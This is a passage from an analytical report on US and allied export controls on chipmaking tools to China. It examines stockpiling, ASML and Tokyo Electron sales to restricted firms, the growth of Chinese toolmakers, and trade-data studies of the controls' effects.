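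But renewed fears in year 2 would only bring spending back to $10 million. To spend $15 million again, the fab would have to bring forward $10 million from year 3. To do the same in year 3, it would have to bring forward $15 million from year 4, which is more than that year's whole budget. China's billings in 2025 stayed close to their 2024 peak. Either buyers brought forward ever larger sums, or Chinese fabs needed more tools than before, which is a much simpler explanation.

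Chinese purchases of lithography machines may already have begun to fall. ASML (2025) warned in October 2025 that Chinese demand in 2026 would be "significantly lower" than in the previous two years and that this would probably reduce its DUV business. China's share of ASML's sales then dropped to 14% by the second quarter of 2026. Large orders from Korea and Taiwan explain some of that drop, but the value of sales to China fell too. ASML (2025) reported machine sales of €5.6 billion for the third quarter of 2025, so China's 42% share was worth about €2.35 billion. For the second quarter of 2026, ASML (2026) reported total sales of €9.3 billion, including service, and 14% of that is only €1.3 billion.

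China's total billings still grew in that quarter, so the weakness was specific to ASML or to lithography. The rush of 2023 was strongest in lithography, so a gap left by early purchases is a reasonable explanation, but Caixin Global attributes the weaker demand to US export controls. Parameter's *ASML Stock Surges on Earnings Beat While China Concerns Emerge* reports that in October 2025 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, dismissed concerns about stockpiling, though a toolmaker has an interest in reassuring its investors. TrendForce reports that ASML still expected China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. ASML forecast total sales of at least €43 billion, so China's share would be about €8.6 billion or more, which would require a strong recovery in the second half of the year.

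Chinese lithography machines are unlikely to have replaced ASML's, since lithography remains one of China's weakest segments (Tavenner, 2026, *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*). The test is harder to apply to other tools, because Chinese suppliers' share of the tools installed in China's fabs rose from about 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025 (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) reports that the share was about 23% when measured by spending on new tools, and that a worldwide shortage of tools is pushing more Chinese buyers towards local makers. If China's imports of etching or deposition tools fall in the next few years, it may be because fabs are buying Chinese ones, whether or not they stockpiled foreign tools in 2023.

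## What do the figures show about the effects of export controls?

Record sales to China don't prove that export controls have failed, though people often assume they do. Companies can still legally export most chipmaking tools to China, as Silverado notes, and a fab can spend billions of dollars on those tools without making any advanced chips.

An effective export control can increase total equipment billings in China. Suppose a control blocks $5 billion in advanced tool sales, but buyers who fear further controls bring forward $8 billion in other purchases. Billings would rise by $3 billion, although China received none of the controlled tools. Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing what China would have bought without them, which nobody can observe.

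### What the House committee found

The most detailed evidence on China's buyers comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained sales data from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. The committee estimates that these five companies supply 80–85% of the world market. China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024, which was 66% more than in 2022 and made up 39% of their worldwide revenue.

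These figures have the usual limits of company revenue data, but the committee converted euros and yen at fixed rates, so currency swings do not affect the growth rate. That rate is close to the one in the billing statistics, where China's total rose 75% over the same two years.

The committee also counted sales to "restricted" companies, meaning those on any of three US government lists and their known affiliates. These sales are not necessarily illegal. Five restricted companies, including SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, were among every toolmaker's 30 largest Chinese customers. The table shows sales to companies that were already restricted when they bought the tools.

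| Toolmaker | Sales in 2024 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research | $0.79 billion | Down 56% |
| ASML | $2.98 billion | More than tripled, with Tokyo Electron |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion | More than tripled, with ASML |

In one footnote, the committee instead reports that the American companies' sales grew by 16%, perhaps because it swapped two definitions of a restricted company. If the main text is right, the American lists restrained American toolmakers, but ASML and Tokyo Electron, which mostly follow Dutch and Japanese rules, sold more to the same buyers.

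Some American sales also moved to other Chinese companies. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies the United States had already listed fell by about $0.9 billion, while its sales to companies listed only later rose by about $2 billion. The committee suspects that the new customers were buying on behalf of the old ones. They may also have been building their own fabs, which sales totals can't rule out.

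Other sales had official approval. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or returned. The committee thinks the approved tools were very probably not advanced.

The committee's lithography data show the effect of a countrywide control most clearly. After the Dutch restrictions, Chinese orders for two of ASML's most advanced immersion models fell to zero in 2024. Orders for the next best model, the older NXT:1980i, nearly tripled, because only certain advanced fabs needed a licence for it. That model can make 7-nanometre chips, though apparently with lower efficiency and more defects. China's share of ASML's immersion machine sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024.

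### The case for countrywide bans

The House committee concluded that governments should restrict tool exports to all of China, not only to named companies. Its proposed ban would cover all tools that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size that fabs use for advanced chips and many older ones. Many of these tools work at several nodes, so a company that buys one for mature chips could use it for advanced chips or pass it to a restricted company. Under a countrywide ban, officials would not have to work out who would end up using each tool.

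The committee also argues that a broad ban would slow Chinese toolmakers, because they would have to replace every kind of foreign tool at once and would have fewer customers to learn from as China's chip industry shrank. This is the least certain part of its case, since the ban would also remove these toolmakers' foreign competitors from the Chinese market. The committee responds that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much state money as they can use. It accepts that the ban would affect much mature-chip production and suggests that toolmakers could continue to service some existing lines.

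Each toolmaker told the committee that it complied with export controls or had sufficient procedures for doing so, and the committee did not accuse any of breaking the law. Some said their sales to China had risen because of the backlog of orders from 2021 and 2022. ASML objected to the suggestion that its machines could make chips at 3 to 5 nanometres. It said this would also require advanced deposition and etching tools, and that the share of working chips would probably be too low to make economic sense.

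Mark Dougherty, president of Tokyo Electron's American unit, said in 2025 that the industry's sales to China had started to decline that year, partly because of new rules (Reuters, *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*, 2025). China's total billings barely fell in 2025, so any decline was small or mainly affected particular companies.

Pressure for stricter controls continued after the committee's report. Witnesses at a congressional hearing blamed gaps in allied controls, weak enforcement and too few staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China* describes a letter in which lawmakers asked for a ban on virtually all tools except those China can make itself.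 In April 2026, lawmakers introduced a bill to hold ASML and Tokyo Electron to the tougher American rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026).

### Did American toolmakers lose out to foreign rivals?

Critics argue that the controls shift American companies' sales to competitors. Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War* (2024) reports this view in its headline. CSIS (2024) warned that Chinese companies were "designing out" American technology by replacing it with products from China or third countries.

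Customs data seem to support the critics. The table adds each country's share to Hsiao's import figures.

| Imports by origin | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $18.7 billion | $27.4 billion |
| United States | $2.97 billion (16%) | $2.85 billion (10%) |
| Netherlands | $2.56 billion (14%) | $7.24 billion (26%) |

By 2025, direct imports from the United States were only about $2 billion, though that figure may cover a different set of tools. Direct imports also leave out the tools that American companies ship from factories abroad. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 paper by Gregory Allen, compares the three big American toolmakers' equipment sales in China with direct American exports of such equipment to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told Allen that companies originally shipped from other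 countries largely as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to exports from American soil. Some of the apparent loss of sales was therefore a loss of production in the United States.

Company revenue is a better test. The House committee does not give each toolmaker's revenue from China, but its figures allow an estimate when combined with the revenue shares in Caixin Global's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025):

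- **Tokyo Electron:** its $1.23 billion of sales to restricted companies was 21.3% of its revenue from China, which was therefore about $5.8 billion.
- **ASML:** subtracting the other four companies' revenue from the total leaves about $32 billion worldwide. China's 36% share of that was about $11.5 billion.
- **The three American companies:** the rest of the $38 billion, or about $21 billion.

ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies more than tripled from 2022 to 2024, while those sales' share of their China revenue rose by half. Their total revenue from China must therefore have more than doubled, from less than $9 billion. That leaves the American companies with at least $14 billion of the roughly $23 billion that China spent in 2022. The American companies' share of the five companies' China revenue fell from more than 60% to about 54%, even though China was buying more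 from them.

Part of that fall in the American share came from China's rush to buy lithography machines from ASML. ASML has no American competitor in lithography, so those purchases didn't take sales from Applied Materials or Lam. Tokyo Electron competes with them directly, but the published figures don't show how much of its growth came from sales they lost.

The American companies did lose some business. Applied Materials expected wider American curbs to cut its revenue by $600 million in its 2026 financial year, according to TrendForce. That is about 3% of what the three companies together sold to China in 2024.

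CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that lost market share could eventually weaken American toolmakers by reducing the revenue they can spend on new technology. Allen replies that chipmakers elsewhere will buy the tools if China can't, since demand for tools ultimately depends on demand for chips. This is a good answer when a control keeps every supplier out of China, but not when a Japanese or Chinese company gets the sale instead.

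### How far have Chinese toolmakers replaced foreign ones?

In 2025, Chinese toolmakers accounted for 23% of new purchases by value and 35% of installed tools, according to estimates that 이 attributes to the Chinese research firm JW Insights. The 23% figure is more useful, and it agrees with Yole Group's estimate.

The installed share is harder to interpret. When domestic suppliers are gaining market share, they should account for less of the installed tools than of new purchases. Here the installed share is higher, presumably because it counts machines and Chinese machines are cheaper. The rise from 25% to 35% in one year is also surprisingly fast. Even if half of the machines added in 2025 were Chinese, the total number in China's fabs would have had to grow by two thirds, assuming none were retired.

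Recent company results show growth, but also signs of a slowdown. *半导体设备企业三季报* (张, 2026) reports that Naura's revenue rose 15% to 31.5 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2026, but only 1.3% in the third quarter. Its gross margin fell from 41.4% to 39.4%, partly because it gave large buyers discounts to win market share. AMEC's net profit rose 241% over the three quarters, but investment gains account for much of the increase. Its order book is a better sign of demand. AMEC held more than 18 billion yuan of orders in the first half of the year, with deliveries booked into the first half of 2027.

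These results are weak evidence of the latest controls' effects. 张 notes that customers typically take three to 24 months to test a tool before the toolmaker can record the revenue, so sales in 2026 partly reflect decisions from 2024 and 2025.

It is also doubtful that the controls started the growth. China published a roadmap in 2015, seven years before the broad American controls, with official targets for domestic tools, as CSIS describes:

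| Deadline | Target |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Domestic suppliers provide 50% of process equipment for 90 to 32 nanometres |
| 2025 | Domestic suppliers provide 30% of process equipment for 20 to 14 nanometres |
| 2025 | China makes its own immersion DUV machines |
| 2030 | China makes its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced kind |

State funding for Chinese toolmakers also began before 2022. AMEC received an investment from China's national chip fund in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Research spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers was growing very fast before 2022, and its growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. But money has not been enough in every field. When the House committee reported in October 2025, China had not produced a commercially viable immersion lithography machine, though SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype.

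Fear of export controls may have contributed to the growth of Chinese toolmakers even before 2022. In 2018 the United States cut off sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. The following year, YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, although no significant American controls applied to it at the time. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on the campaign. The years before 2022 are therefore a poor guide to how Chinese toolmakers would have grown without controls.

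The later controls probably helped Chinese toolmakers by giving Chinese fabs more reason to buy domestic tools, but hurt them by cutting off legal access to American parts and expertise. The subsidies and targets explain why the industry was already growing, while the controls plausibly made its customers more willing to try its tools.

### What would China have bought without the controls?

Two studies use trade data to estimate what would have happened without the controls. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) examined monthly exports of 32 chip-related product types from January 2017 to August 2024. They measured how exports of the controlled types to China changed after each American control, then compared this with changes in exports of the same products to other countries and of uncontrolled chip-related products to China. The comparison should remove the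 effect of a product selling better everywhere or of China buying more chip-related products of every kind.

One study estimated that the controls raised tool exports to China from countries other than the United States by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. The estimated increase was 139% for the European Union, 94% for Singapore and 65% for Japan. The study found no significant change in American tool exports, with a central estimate of a 19% rise and a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 49%.

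Taken at face value, these results mean that China bought more foreign tools than it would have without the controls. Early buying explains the extra purchases better than the replacement of American exports alone, because those exports did not clearly fall. Bonnet and colleagues also suggest that Chinese companies expected European and Japanese controls. Some of Singapore's increase may have come from American toolmakers' factories there.

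The main weakness of this method is that it cannot separate the effect of the controls from China's fab building if, for unrelated reasons, that building required more of the controlled types of tool in particular after 2022. When the researchers allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader product groups, the estimated increase fell from 66% to 37%. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size. The data also end too early to show whether China later bought less.

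*The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (Hayakawa, 2024) reached a different result for American exports. Using data to September 2023, it estimated that the October 2022 controls reduced American tool exports to China by 63%. The method compares American exports with other countries' exports of the same products to China, so it can show a reduction even when American sales haven't fallen. For example, if American exports stayed at $100 million while exports from comparable countries rose from $100 million to $270 million, American exports would be 63% lower than if they had kept pace.

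That difference probably explains part of the disagreement, but perhaps not all. Hayakawa's result did not change when the model treated Japan and the Netherlands separately, so their surge alone can't explain the result. The comparison countries also include Singapore and Malaysia, where American companies make tools, so shifting production there would look like an American loss. Neither study can separate advanced tools from mature ones, because the customs categories combine them.

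### Measures closer to the controls' aim

The effects of the controls would be easier to judge from the number of tools China receives for each node, the number of advanced wafers its fabs process, and the yield, which is the share of chips on those wafers that work. A higher yield can raise output without any new purchases. For example, a fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 AI chips on each, makes 120,000 working chips a month at a yield of 20% and 360,000 at a yield of 60%, with the same tools and the same billings.

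The public evidence on advanced production is more favourable to the controls than the sales figures are. The House committee, which wants much stricter rules, acknowledges they have had "some success". It found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown only a little since the United States restricted SMIC in 2020, while its share of mature-chip production was rising. Export Compliance Daily reports that Kevin Xu, a former Commerce Department official, told a podcast in 2024 that the controls were "actually working reasonably well".

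Estimates of China's output of AI chips vary widely, however. The committee cites an American government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, but also an outside analysis that put production of one Ascend model alone at 800,000. The higher estimate was based on Huawei being able to use a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory, and the same analysis projected that production would fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained scarce. Even 800,000 would be a small fraction of the more than 14 million AI chips that American companies were expected to produce and deploy in the United States in 2025.
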